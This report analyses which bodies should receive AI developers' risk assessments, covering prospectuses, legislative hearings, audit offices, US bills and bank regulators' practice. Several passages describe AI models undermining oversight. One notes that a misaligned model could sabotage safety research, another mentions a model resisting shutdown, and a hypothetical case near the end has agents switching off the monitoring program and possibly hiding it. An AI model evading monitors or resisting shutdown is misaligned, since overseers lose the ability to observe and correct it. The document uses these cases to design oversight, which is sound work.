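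Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, pointed out that Anthropic's models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. The company warned that its ability to measure alignment "may decline". It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover the losses from an AI catastrophe.

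The prospectus SpaceX filed on 20 May has 38 pages of risk factors, covering rockets and satellites as well as AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* highlighted a more immediate AI risk than extinction. SpaceX disclosed allegations that people had used its AI products to make explicit images of others without their consent, including sexualised images of children, and warned of lawsuits and government action.

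A prospectus carries more legal weight than a blog post because a company's officers and directors sign it, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI commented that talking about existential risk had so far had few consequences for the company. Listed companies must also keep reporting to investors, so Anthropic will have to update its risk factors as its models change.

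The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, does not vouch for any of this. The cover of SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that the SEC has not "passed on the adequacy or accuracy" of the prospectus. SEC staff may ask a company for a clearer explanation, but they don't test its models. A warning that something "could" happen also gives readers no idea how likely it is.

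Securities law is designed to protect investors, whose concerns may differ from the public's. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) points out that the company owed its warning to people buying shares, although the danger extends to people who never would. Investors bought a record $81.3 billion of shares anyway, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the price rose 17 per cent on the first day. They may have thought the risk was remote, but even an investor who took extinction seriously would have had little financial reason to avoid Anthropic in particular, since no other investment would survive it. Investors are more likely to punish a developer for risks that would hurt that company alone, such as lawsuits or the loss of a large customer.

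The procedure for share offerings could still be useful for risk assessments. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June, almost five months before the public saw the prospectus. *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) explains that a company must publish its filing and all its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Officials can therefore question a company in private, and the public can later see what changed. A similar rule would discourage AI developers from showing a finding to the regulator and then quietly removing it from the public version, though someone would have to take out any dangerous details before publication.

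Publication before the sale also gives outsiders a chance to object. Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks* reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to postpone SpaceX's offering because of what she called "troubling gaps" in the company's books. The offering went ahead in June and raised $75 billion.

### Documents written to reassure

A company has good reason to make a document reassuring if it knows that customers, investors and critics will read it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought this had happened even in the long list of risks in Anthropic's prospectus. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger "quite a lot". In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had written that AI could kill all humans and put the chance of this within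 the decade above 10 per cent. The prospectus uses the alarming phrase "catastrophic or existential risks" but gives investors no such estimate.

The objection is a good reason to read a public assessment skeptically but a weaker reason not to publish one, because even a reassuring document contains claims that other people can test, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's safety commitments. The Commission decided to investigate X partly because of X's report, and outside experts might have found the same faults, or others, if they had been able to read it.

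Publication also lets readers compare a risk assessment with documents the company wrote under different pressures. Naming a danger in a prospectus can protect a company from later claims that it misled investors, while a low rating in a risk assessment helps to justify releasing the model. In August, Anthropic gave a "low" rating to a particular risk from its own systems, and in October it warned investors about threats to humanity from advanced AI in general. Both statements can be true because the warning was broader, but a reader who has both can ask what Anthropic would have to observe before it raised the rating further.

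By specifying what companies must publish, a law can also limit their ability to play down risks. A developer can easily describe a risk as "very low", but a bad test result is harder to disguise when the method and full results are published together. EU Model Reports already contain this material. If the AI Office published the parts that are safe to release, researchers could check the company's conclusions against them. However, the company would still have chosen most of the tests, and fear of publicity might make its report to the AI Office less frank.

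## The case for the legislature, with an audit office to help it

Publishing an assessment lets anyone read it but doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. A legislature can question the people who wrote it and change the law if their answers are unsatisfactory. Few people propose making the legislature the only recipient, and legislators rarely ask for that. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules, including the lack of any legal power to access models. But it concluded that decisions about acceptable risk must rest "with Government, accountable to Parliament". To hold the government accountable, Parliament needs enough information to judge its decisions, though not necessarily every file.

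One reason to give legislators more information is that they write the law. An agency that finds a danger outside its powers can only ask for more powers, as the EU's AI Office may have to do if the AI Act's research exemption covers the summer's hacking incidents. Legislators can grant those powers and pay for the staff to use them. They now often learn of problems from the press. After the attack on Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to ask what reporting rules applied to such incidents. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), describes the attack only "as has been widely reported".

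A legislature also includes the government's opponents. A minister can tell officials to keep quiet about a worrying assessment but can't give that order to the opposition, which holds four of the 11 seats on the business committee. Opposition members gain from exposing a failure that the government has overlooked or hidden. They may exaggerate it, but other members can reply.

### What hearings achieved in 2026

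Legislators can ask follow-up questions in public, which a reader of a written assessment can't do. On 13 October, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from three panels in one afternoon, according to its *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). Former employees of AI developers went first. An hour later, MPs questioned policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and then officials, including the director of the UK's AI Security Institute. MPs put the former employees' evidence straight to the companies, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The chair, Liam Byrne, said senior officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

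The committee published its report five weeks later. A regulator could have interviewed the same people, but probably in private, and it would not have questioned its own government's officials. But no UK law requires developers to give MPs their risk assessments, so the committee had limited ways to check whether the companies' answers were complete.

The European Parliament had more trouble getting witnesses. Its internal market committee debated the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model on 6 May, but the company declined to take part. LaCasse wrote that this was reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*, members from two political groups criticised the company's absence. They could still question the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, but neither could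 speak for Anthropic.

Anthropic appeared on 14 July at a hearing on advanced AI risks, which SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation* described as the first of its kind in Brussels. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a technical employee who had joined in April. White's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that many questions concerned Europe's dependence on American AI, because in June the US government had temporarily stopped foreigners from using Anthropic's strongest models.

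Greenberg said that about 150 organisations were using Anthropic's models to look for security flaws and had found more than 10,000 in the first month. He also expected rival developers to have models with similar abilities within months. This was useful, but members learned little from it about how Anthropic judged the risks of its own models. A technical employee may understand a model better than a policy chief, but is less able to make commitments for the company. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member, told Politico the hearing showed that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe".

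Australian senators had a similar problem. Stan's *Australian inquiry asks Altman and Amodei to testify* (2026) reports that a Greens-led Senate inquiry invited the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to testify after an OpenAI agent got into the country's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI had taken almost three months to report the breach. "This can't all be done behind closed doors," said the inquiry's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young. Stan's *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI* reports that both chief executives missed the hearing on 1 October, although Anthropic asked for another date. Days later, The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026) reported that both companies had sent representatives to Australia for a parliamentary inquiry.

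A legislature's power to compel testimony is therefore most useful where the developers are based. Committees of the US Congress can issue subpoenas, and a witness who defies one risks prosecution for contempt. The European Parliament has no comparable power over companies. UK committees can formally demand documents and witnesses but struggle to enforce those demands, especially against people abroad. They have occasionally succeeded when the person happened to be visiting. In 2018, a Commons committee investigating disinformation made the founder of an American software company, who was in London, hand over internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and it published many of them the following month.

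### Three ways to inform a legislature

| Route | Who reads the full assessment | What legislators receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers report directly | A committee and its staff | The assessment itself | Few staff can check it, and the committee can't order a remedy |
| An agency passes reports on | The agency | A notice or summary | Legislators depend on the agency's account |
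| An audit office reads the files | The auditors | The auditors' findings | Audits are slow, and auditors' powers mainly cover governments |

Under the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU, legislators don't receive full assessments directly. Members who want information from a developer usually have to ask for it, as Representative Casar did when he wrote to Anthropic about its test runs. In Congress a single member can't issue a subpoena, and the majority party controls the committees that can.

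If developers reported directly to Congress, no agency official could bury a finding before it got there. But Congress can't itself enforce the law against a company, and passing a new law takes months at best. If an assessment showed that a developer should switch off a model within a week, the committee that received it would have to persuade an agency to act, and that agency would need the assessment too.

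### A duty to tell congressional leaders

In the United States, the White House has begun to collect incident reports without a new law. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes how a White House task force told developers in October to disclose incidents immediately. The task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process. A president can set up such a process without giving Congress any right to know what developers report, but a statute could add that right.

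The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477), which Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the U.S. House on 25 June 2026, would do this for some reports. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which developers and models it covered. Those developers would have seven days to report a dangerous event or ability, or less if there was an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

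Despite its title, the bill covers more than incidents. Developers would have to report some dangerous abilities even if nobody had used them, such as a model's ability to give serious help with a biological weapon or to automate AI research unprompted. They would also have to report near misses, where only luck had prevented an incident. A risk assessment would contain these findings, and the bill doesn't limit them to released models. But developers wouldn't have to hand over the assessment itself, so Commerce might learn that a model was dangerous without seeing why the company thought its safeguards were adequate.

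The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to inform ten members of Congress of each report, within 48 hours if it showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm and within 30 days otherwise. The ten are the Speaker, the House minority leader, the two party leaders in the Senate and the chairs of six committees, including both intelligence committees. In *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, welcomed the bill, saying it would provide "a reliable window" into dangerous capabilities without dictating how companies innovate.

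Congress itself would get less information. Commerce would only have to "inform" the ten members, not send them the report, and would decide which cases were urgent. The bill also leaves out the senior minority member of each committee. Commerce would inform four members of the majority and one of the minority in each chamber, so a party that controlled both chambers would have eight of the ten places. If the president also belonged to that party, the opposition would depend on two members for this information.

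The bill would also let governments use a report only to respond to a danger or to enforce the reporting duty, not otherwise to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement case against it. Developers might then write more frankly, but a committee chair who learned of a reckless safety decision couldn't simply pass the report to a regulator and expect a fine. Congress could still change the law. H.R. 9477 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

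### What members may say about a secret

The US intelligence committees show how legislators can receive secrets, though they can sometimes do little with them. The executive must keep both committees informed of intelligence activities, including significant failures. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight members of Congress: the party leaders in each chamber and the senior member of each party on each committee. Each party has four of these places, a much more even split than in H.R. 9477.

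Members who receive classified information generally can't repeat it in public. House members take an oath of secrecy before they see any, and either chamber can discipline a member who reveals it. An intelligence committee can vote to publish a secret it thinks the public should know. If the president objects, the full chamber can decide. In practice, the committees almost always negotiate with the executive over what to release.

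In 2003, officials briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, on a secret programme that monitored communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer, and couldn't evaluate the programme because the rules barred him from consulting staff. He kept a copy of the letter and released it in 2005, after the press revealed the programme.

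Senator Ron Wyden, another member of the committee, tried to warn the public in 2011. He told the Senate that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting a surveillance law, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. Most people found out two years later, from documents that the contractor Edward Snowden leaked.

H.R. 9477 doesn't say whether the ten members of Congress briefed by Commerce could bring technical staff or what they could say afterwards. A member who heard that a model was resisting shutdown might be unable to get expert help in assessing the report or to raise it publicly. Congress could fix this by naming cleared specialists who may read the report, and by letting members disclose at least that it exists and whether they are satisfied with the government's response.

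### How the UK's audit office reports to Parliament

An audit office can read more files than a committee could manage and tell legislators what matters in them. In the UK, the Comptroller and Auditor General heads the National Audit Office. The holder is an officer of the House of Commons who serves a single ten-year term, and ministers can't give the holder orders. A typical examination of how well a department spends its money goes as follows:

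1. The Comptroller chooses the subject. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, can make suggestions, but the Comptroller decides.
2. Auditors collect evidence. Under the National Audit Act 1983, they can see the documents they reasonably need and ask officials to explain them.
3. The audit office shows its draft to the department, so that the two can settle disputes about the facts. The conclusions remain the Comptroller's.
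4. The Comptroller reports to the House of Commons, and the audit office publishes the report.
5. The Public Accounts Committee usually questions the department's most senior official, who is personally responsible to Parliament for its spending.
6. The committee publishes its own report with recommendations.
7. The government replies, normally within two months, in a document called a Treasury minute. It accepts or rejects each recommendation and gives a target date for those it accepts.
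8. The Treasury later publishes progress reports, and the committee can call officials back if they fall behind.

The government has to answer each recommendation, so officials can't quietly ignore the ones they dislike. The government accepts most recommendations, although departments often finish implementing them late. Committee members have less to gain from party arguments because they mainly question officials rather than ministers.

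The Comptroller can't question the merits of the government's policy objectives, so the audit office could report that officials weren't reading AI developers' assessments, but not that Parliament had set the wrong limit on acceptable risk. In 2023, the office examined whether Ofcom, the communications regulator, was ready to enforce new online safety rules, and it reported before most of those rules took effect. A similar early check on an AI regulator could identify a shortage of specialists before the first difficult assessment arrived.

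### How the US audit office obtains records

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) must examine a programme if either chamber of Congress orders an examination or a committee with jurisdiction requests one. It can also start an examination itself. The U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* requires federal agencies to give GAO the information it needs about their activities.

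If an agency doesn't produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can send the agency's head a written request. The agency then has 20 days to describe what it is withholding and explain why. If GAO still can't inspect the record, it can report the refusal to Congress, the president and other senior officials. GAO can sue after another 20 days, and a court can punish an agency that disobeys its order.

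However, GAO can't sue for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence, or for records that another law specifically withholds from GAO. The president or the White House budget director can also block a suit by certifying that the record falls under certain exemptions from the freedom-of-information law and that its release would be likely to impair the government's work substantially. The intelligence exception could matter for AI because, under Senator Warner's bill, developers would give their models to the National Security Agency, and a president might try to designate the agency's testing of them as intelligence work.

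GAO tested its power to sue in a dispute over the records of an energy policy group led by Vice President Cheney. After weeks of argument, it sent a formal request on 18 July 2001. GAO complained that Cheney's representatives had "focused entirely" on its authority to investigate instead of looking for a compromise. It sued in 2002, arguing in *Walker v. Cheney reply* that the vice president counted as the head of an agency. A federal judge dismissed the case that December, ruling that the Comptroller General had not suffered the kind of injury that would let him sue. GAO didn't appeal.

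In a 2017 law, the U.S. Congress restated GAO's right to obtain records and sue for them. That strengthens GAO's position, but a court could still find that the Constitution requires a more direct injury before GAO can sue. GAO gets most of what it needs by negotiation, and an agency that refuses has to consider how Congress will react. In a serious dispute, though, an administration might be able to withhold the records until the AI model concerned was obsolete.

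### How often agencies follow the advice

GAO can't order an agency to adopt its recommendations, but *Agency reports*, a section of the U.S. Code, requires the agency's head to tell congressional committees in writing what the agency has done or plans to do about each one. In fiscal year 2025, GAO made 1,833 new recommendations and testified 46 times before committees and subcommittees.

GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* reports that agencies and Congress typically carry out more than 70 per cent of GAO's recommendations. It also reports that, by March 2026, they had fully addressed 1,538 of the 2,148 recommendations from GAO's long-running work on duplicated programmes and possible savings, and partly addressed another 124, or 77 per cent in all. FedScoop quoted a GAO director who said that agencies "continue to be responsive" despite attacks on GAO from the White House. Congress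 follows GAO's advice to it at a similar rate. FEDmanager's *GAO* reports that nearly a quarter of the 1,150 or so recommendations GAO had made to Congress since 2000 remained unresolved in April.

These are good results for a body that can only advise. But GAO itself decides when a recommendation counts as done, and it usually measures its overall success rate after four years. Frontier developers replace their models much faster than that. Some problems have also persisted through many rounds of advice. GAO's list of high-risk government operations has included the Environmental Protection Agency's system for assessing toxic chemicals since 2009 and the nation's cybersecurity since 1997.

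### Extending an audit to company files

Audit offices normally examine governments. GAO can subpoena a company's records only if another law or an agreement with the company already gives it access. So if a risk assessment exists only inside Anthropic or OpenAI, GAO has no general right to read it. The UK audit office's main rights likewise come from a department's or regulator's use of public money.

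GAO could read more if developers had to report to a federal agency, because their reports would become agency records. H.R. 9477 would exempt the reports from freedom-of-information requests but would not withhold them from GAO. GAO could therefore probably check whether Commerce had understood a warning and told Congress on time. In California, the State Auditor has broad access to state agencies' records, so legislators could ask for an audit of whether anyone at Cal OES reads the confidential summaries.

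Bank supervision offers a precedent. Examiners from federal agencies write confidential reports on banks, and the U.S. Code's *General Duties and Powers* lets GAO read samples of those reports along with the examiners' working papers. GAO generally can't identify an open bank in what it publishes, but agencies can't use this rule to withhold information from an authorised committee of Congress. A similar law for AI would let GAO compare a developer's full assessment with the agency's notes on it and judge whether officials had asked sensible questions.

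To compare the assessment with the developer's own test records, GAO would need a new law giving it access to the company. Congress would have to limit GAO to reading the records and reporting on them. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that gave the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, a decisive role in federal budget cuts, ruling that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

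### Staff, leaks and party politics

Few legislators could themselves check a developer's test of whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, but they have some help. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing from the House of Commons' own research service, introduced MPs to the subject the day before the October hearing. A briefing like this helps members ask better questions but can't show whether a developer tested its model properly. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and GAO now does some of its work.

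GAO could hire AI specialists and use outside experts, but it is short of money. Its 2027 budget request would cut almost 150 of its roughly 3,350 full-time posts, and it plans to fill only the most essential vacancies. A new duty to examine AI assessments would need its own funding. GAO could begin by checking how an agency handles the reports it receives, which requires less technical skill than repeating a developer's tests.

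Leaks are a more serious objection to direct reporting. Legislators have legal protection that officials lack. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. The Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for doing so. A member who read out a way to get around a bioweapons filter might also escape prosecution, and nobody could make the information secret again.

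Sending the file to an audit office first reduces this risk, because most members see only the findings. GAO's staff must keep a record as confidential as the agency that supplied it must, and they face the same penalties for disclosure. But the law on GAO's access doesn't allow it to withhold information from Congress. So a committee could still demand the dangerous details, and it would need secure rooms and strict limits on who could read them.

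Party politics can affect whether anyone asks questions. In Australia, the inquiry led by the Greens asked the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, while a second committee, led by the governing Labor Party, did not. An opposition MP chairs the UK's Public Accounts Committee, which helps prevent the government from choosing only easy subjects. GAO accepts requests from senior minority members as well as committee chairs. But in 2025 it spent 96 per cent of its project resources on work Congress had requested or required, which leaves little for an AI investigation that no influential member wants.

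A law could require audits on fixed dates, so a majority friendly to the developers or the president would have to change the law to stop them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, already includes an audit-office study. Recurring audits would be more useful than a single one, because an agency that reads assessments carefully in its first year may have lost its best staff by its third.

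## The case for sending different versions to several bodies

An audit office can check how an agency handles risk assessments only if the agency has them, so even the case for the legislature requires at least two recipients. Some researchers and lawmakers would also give each recipient different information. A legislator deciding whether to change the law needs to know that a danger exists, but does not need the exact steps that defeat a safeguard. An auditor needs those steps to check whether a repair worked. If each recipient gets what it needs for its own decisions, more people can learn about the risks without all of them seeing the most dangerous details.

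### An early scheme for dividing the information

Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) proposed a version of this idea in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, before any of the state laws existed. Under their scheme, governments would receive everything, including details of training runs still under way. Other developers and independent experts would receive risk assessments, evidence of dangerous abilities, reports of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. They would not see commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models.

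Each reader has different decisions to make. Officials who learn that a model has new biological abilities could propose further tests or new rules. A rival developer could revise its safety framework, emergency plans or customer checks. The experts would advise both, especially in fields that officials know little about.

Rival developers could also use these assessments, because a weakness in one company's safeguards may well exist in another's. Kolt and colleagues would share information only with developers that contribute their own. This rewards companies for taking part, but a careless developer that stays out would miss the warnings it most needs.

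Kolt and colleagues say government recipients should be able to keep secrets, understand the material and act on it impartially. They admit that governments will need time to develop these abilities. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each receive the reports in their own field, instead of one body receiving everything.

They also acknowledge that their categories overlap. A technique for making a model behave safely is a safeguard, but it also reveals how the company trains its models, so it could belong in either category. A larger gap is that the scheme doesn't list the public or the legislature as recipients, even though it would let competitors read risk assessments of a kind that California's legislators have no clear right to see.

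### What the FRONTIER Act would send to whom

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed federal attempt to divide the material. LegiScan's *US HB9925* records that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July. The bill developed from the Great American AI Act draft.

Trahan has since revised the bill. On 19 November she released a summary of the new version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version would leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the July bill would have overridden state laws on frontier AI safety. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revision. The provisions below come from the July version.

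The main recipient would be a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint without Senate confirmation. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the president appoints all the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them.

| Document | Who gets the full text | Who gets a redacted text | Who gets only a summary |
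|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report on a new model, including the results of its risk assessments | Under Secretary | Public | None |
| Internal-use assessment | An IVO, if the company is large enough to need one | None | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Yearly audit of whether the developer follows its framework | Developer, and probably the Under Secretary | Public, US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in | Public, alongside the redacted text |
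| Incident report | Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in | None | Congress and the president, as anonymous yearly totals |

The bill would require a developer that redacts a publication to explain why and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. The Under Secretary could then see what had been withheld from the public, which officials in California and Illinois cannot routinely do. The bill is less clear about the yearly audit, because one provision gives officials a redacted copy while the general rule on redactions appears to entitle the Under Secretary to the full text.

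Like California's SB 53, the bill would require developers to submit a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, but it would close two of the gaps in that law. Developers would need the Under Secretary's agreement to use a different schedule, and the Under Secretary would have to review what they submit. The company would still keep the full internal-use assessment unless an independent verification organisation (IVO) asked for it.

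IVOs would have the most access to the largest companies. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years would have to hire one. The IVO could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, including models used internally. It would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, which goes further than the Illinois audit, which checks compliance.

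At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit it first. The report would have to describe any limits on the IVO's access. PolicyRisk notes that the bill exempts these reports from freedom-of-information requests when the Under Secretary holds them.

The developer would choose its IVO, so, as in Illinois, it could pick a lenient one. Licensing might reduce that risk. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. That would give an IVO a strong reason to document the problems it finds.

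According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, an IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model, even inside the company. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, after which the Secretary would need new findings to renew it.

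State attorneys general who opted in could also sue over violations of the reporting rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. This would give officials outside Washington information and a way to act on it. But if the US Attorney General brought a case over the same violations, the state's case would pause. A federal government friendly to a developer could therefore delay a state's case by filing a weak one of its own.

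### What Congress would learn

The Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress would begin in January 2028 and cover only safety incidents, with names removed. Congress would also receive every emergency order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used them. But it would get no regular account of what developers had concluded about their own models. Under H.R. 9477, ten members of Congress would learn about individual dangers, but they wouldn't receive the assessments either.

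The bill would also have GAO report every year on the market for IVOs, examine their independence from the AI industry and recommend ways to preserve it. These reports could reveal whether developers were favouring the most lenient IVOs, which no single IVO's report would show. However, they would not cover how well the Under Secretary reads developers' submissions, where a failure could be just as serious.

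Employees might be the first to notice if a summary left something out. The bill would let members of the public report incidents confidentially, but *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises it for dropping the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. Without those protections, an employee could lose their job for alerting the Under Secretary.

### The other federal proposals

The rival proposals differ mainly in who examines the evidence and how hard it would be to stop a model.

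| Proposal | Who examines models | How the government could stop one | State AI safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs | Emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce | July version overrides them; revised version leaves stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Refuse the approval a model needs before release | Leaves stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside companies | The Secretary of Commerce can block release | Leaves stronger ones |
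| Anthropic's leaked draft | Registered evaluators without a licence | Commerce must persuade a federal court | Overrides them |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a regulator to approve a model before its release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer can release a model before officials have read its Model Report. Requiring approval makes it more likely that someone reads the risk assessment before release, but it could also push a small agency to approve models it hasn't understood.

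The SAFE AI Act would rely less on documents and more on government evaluators, who would work inside AI companies and test models before any internal or external use. They could watch tests as they happened and ask why the company had dropped a test that the final report might not mention. But officials who spend months working alongside a developer's staff may come to share the company's view of its risks.

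*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state protections. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues consider the bill the strongest of the three, but warn that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost immediately.

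Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would give more of the work to private evaluators and less power to the regulator. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says an evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. An evaluator that found the risk early in a long assessment might not have to report it for weeks.

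Commerce would then have to make its own case to a federal court. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide "without deference" to either Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

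Evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim still thought the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including companies' security and the risks of automating AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the language on state laws.

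Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants the government to set binding standards and wants independent auditors to examine models before both internal use and release. Some outside auditing may begin before Congress acts. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

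### How bank regulators divide a sensitive report

US banking law has split sensitive reports into public and confidential parts for more than a decade. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the largest banks to write resolution plans, often called living wills. Each plan explains how the bank could go through bankruptcy without seriously damaging the financial system. The bank sends the whole plan to the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the regulators publish only the public section.

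The public section describes the bank's main businesses, its important subsidiaries and its general strategy if it fails. The confidential section includes which operations depend on one another and how much cash each would need in a crisis. Publishing those details could help competitors or frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, much as publishing a weakness in an AI safeguard could help an attacker.

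The public sections have been of limited use on their own. The early ones, from 2012, mostly described the bank's business, and much of that was already in its annual reports. Later ones explained the strategy in more detail, but an outsider still couldn't test the central claim that the plan would work.

The public learned much more from the regulators' verdicts. In April 2016 the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly rejected the plans of five large banks and published the letters they sent to the banks. In the letter to JPMorgan Chase, for example, they said the bank lacked adequate methods for estimating how much cash its subsidiaries would need during a failure. A bank is unlikely to volunteer that in its own summary. When Wells Fargo failed to correct its plan by the deadline, the regulators restricted its expansion until it did.

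An AI regulator could likewise publish a short letter on each risk assessment, saying whether it was adequate and what the developer had to fix. Readers would then have an independent judgement to compare with the company's summary. The letters would need to come much faster than those to the banks, because nearly four years passed between the banks' first plans and the joint rejections.

### A hypothetical case: agents that switch off monitoring

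Suppose a developer uses thousands of AI agents to write its own software. In its internal-use assessment, the developer reports that in 12 of 10,000 long tasks, an agent switched off the program that records the agent's actions. The developer found this by setting tasks in which the recording slowed the agents down. The agents could switch the program off because they had the same permissions as human engineers. The developer plans to move the program to a system the agents can't reach. It plans to finish the move within six weeks and keep using the agents in the meantime.

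| Part of the assessment | Who should read it in full | What others should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Finding: agents switched off monitoring in 12 of 10,000 tasks | Regulator immediately, then the legislature and the public | Nothing further, since everyone gets the finding |
| Test method: the tasks and how the company counted failures | Auditor and regulator | A public description without the exact tasks, which future models might learn to recognise |
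| Safeguard weakness: the permissions and the setting that the agents changed | Auditor and a few technical staff at the regulator | A general warning to other developers now, and a public account after the repair |
| Company plan: six more weeks of use while engineers move the recorder | Regulator and auditor | The deadline to the legislature and the public, and later whether the company met it |

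The finding that agents sometimes switch off monitoring may embarrass the company most, but it is also the safest part to publish because an attacker learns little from it. A legislator, however, could use it to ask the regulator whether other companies have the same problem. The most disputable decision is in the company's plan, where the company chose to accept six more weeks of risk, so the regulator should be able to reject that choice.

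Readers who get only one part may misunderstand it. For example, they may think twelve failures in 10,000 tasks is rare without realizing that a company running a million such tasks a month could expect 1,200 failures at the same rate. The true rate would be higher if the test missed agents that hid what they had done. Someone who has read all four parts, such as the auditor, should therefore confirm that the public finding fairly represents the evidence.

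Kolt and colleagues' scheme would probably reveal the safeguard weakness to participating rivals, because it treats safeguard problems as information for developers to share. A general warning would let rivals check their own systems without telling them how to defeat this developer's safeguards.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary and participating state attorneys general might learn of the problem from the next quarterly summary, if the developer included it. An IVO could read the whole assessment. The developer would have to file an incident report within 72 hours if it reasonably believed that agents had deceived it to avoid monitoring during real work and had materially increased catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the public and Congress might not hear about the finding, although it is the easiest part of the assessment to share safely.

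### Whether several recipients weaken responsibility

When several bodies receive a risk assessment, each may assume that another will act. Bank regulators ran into a version of this problem in 2014, when the FDIC and the Federal Reserve both had the full resolution plans of 11 large banks. The FDIC concluded that the plans were not credible, but the Federal Reserve didn't join that finding. The law allowed penalties only if both agreed, so the banks got more time to improve their plans.

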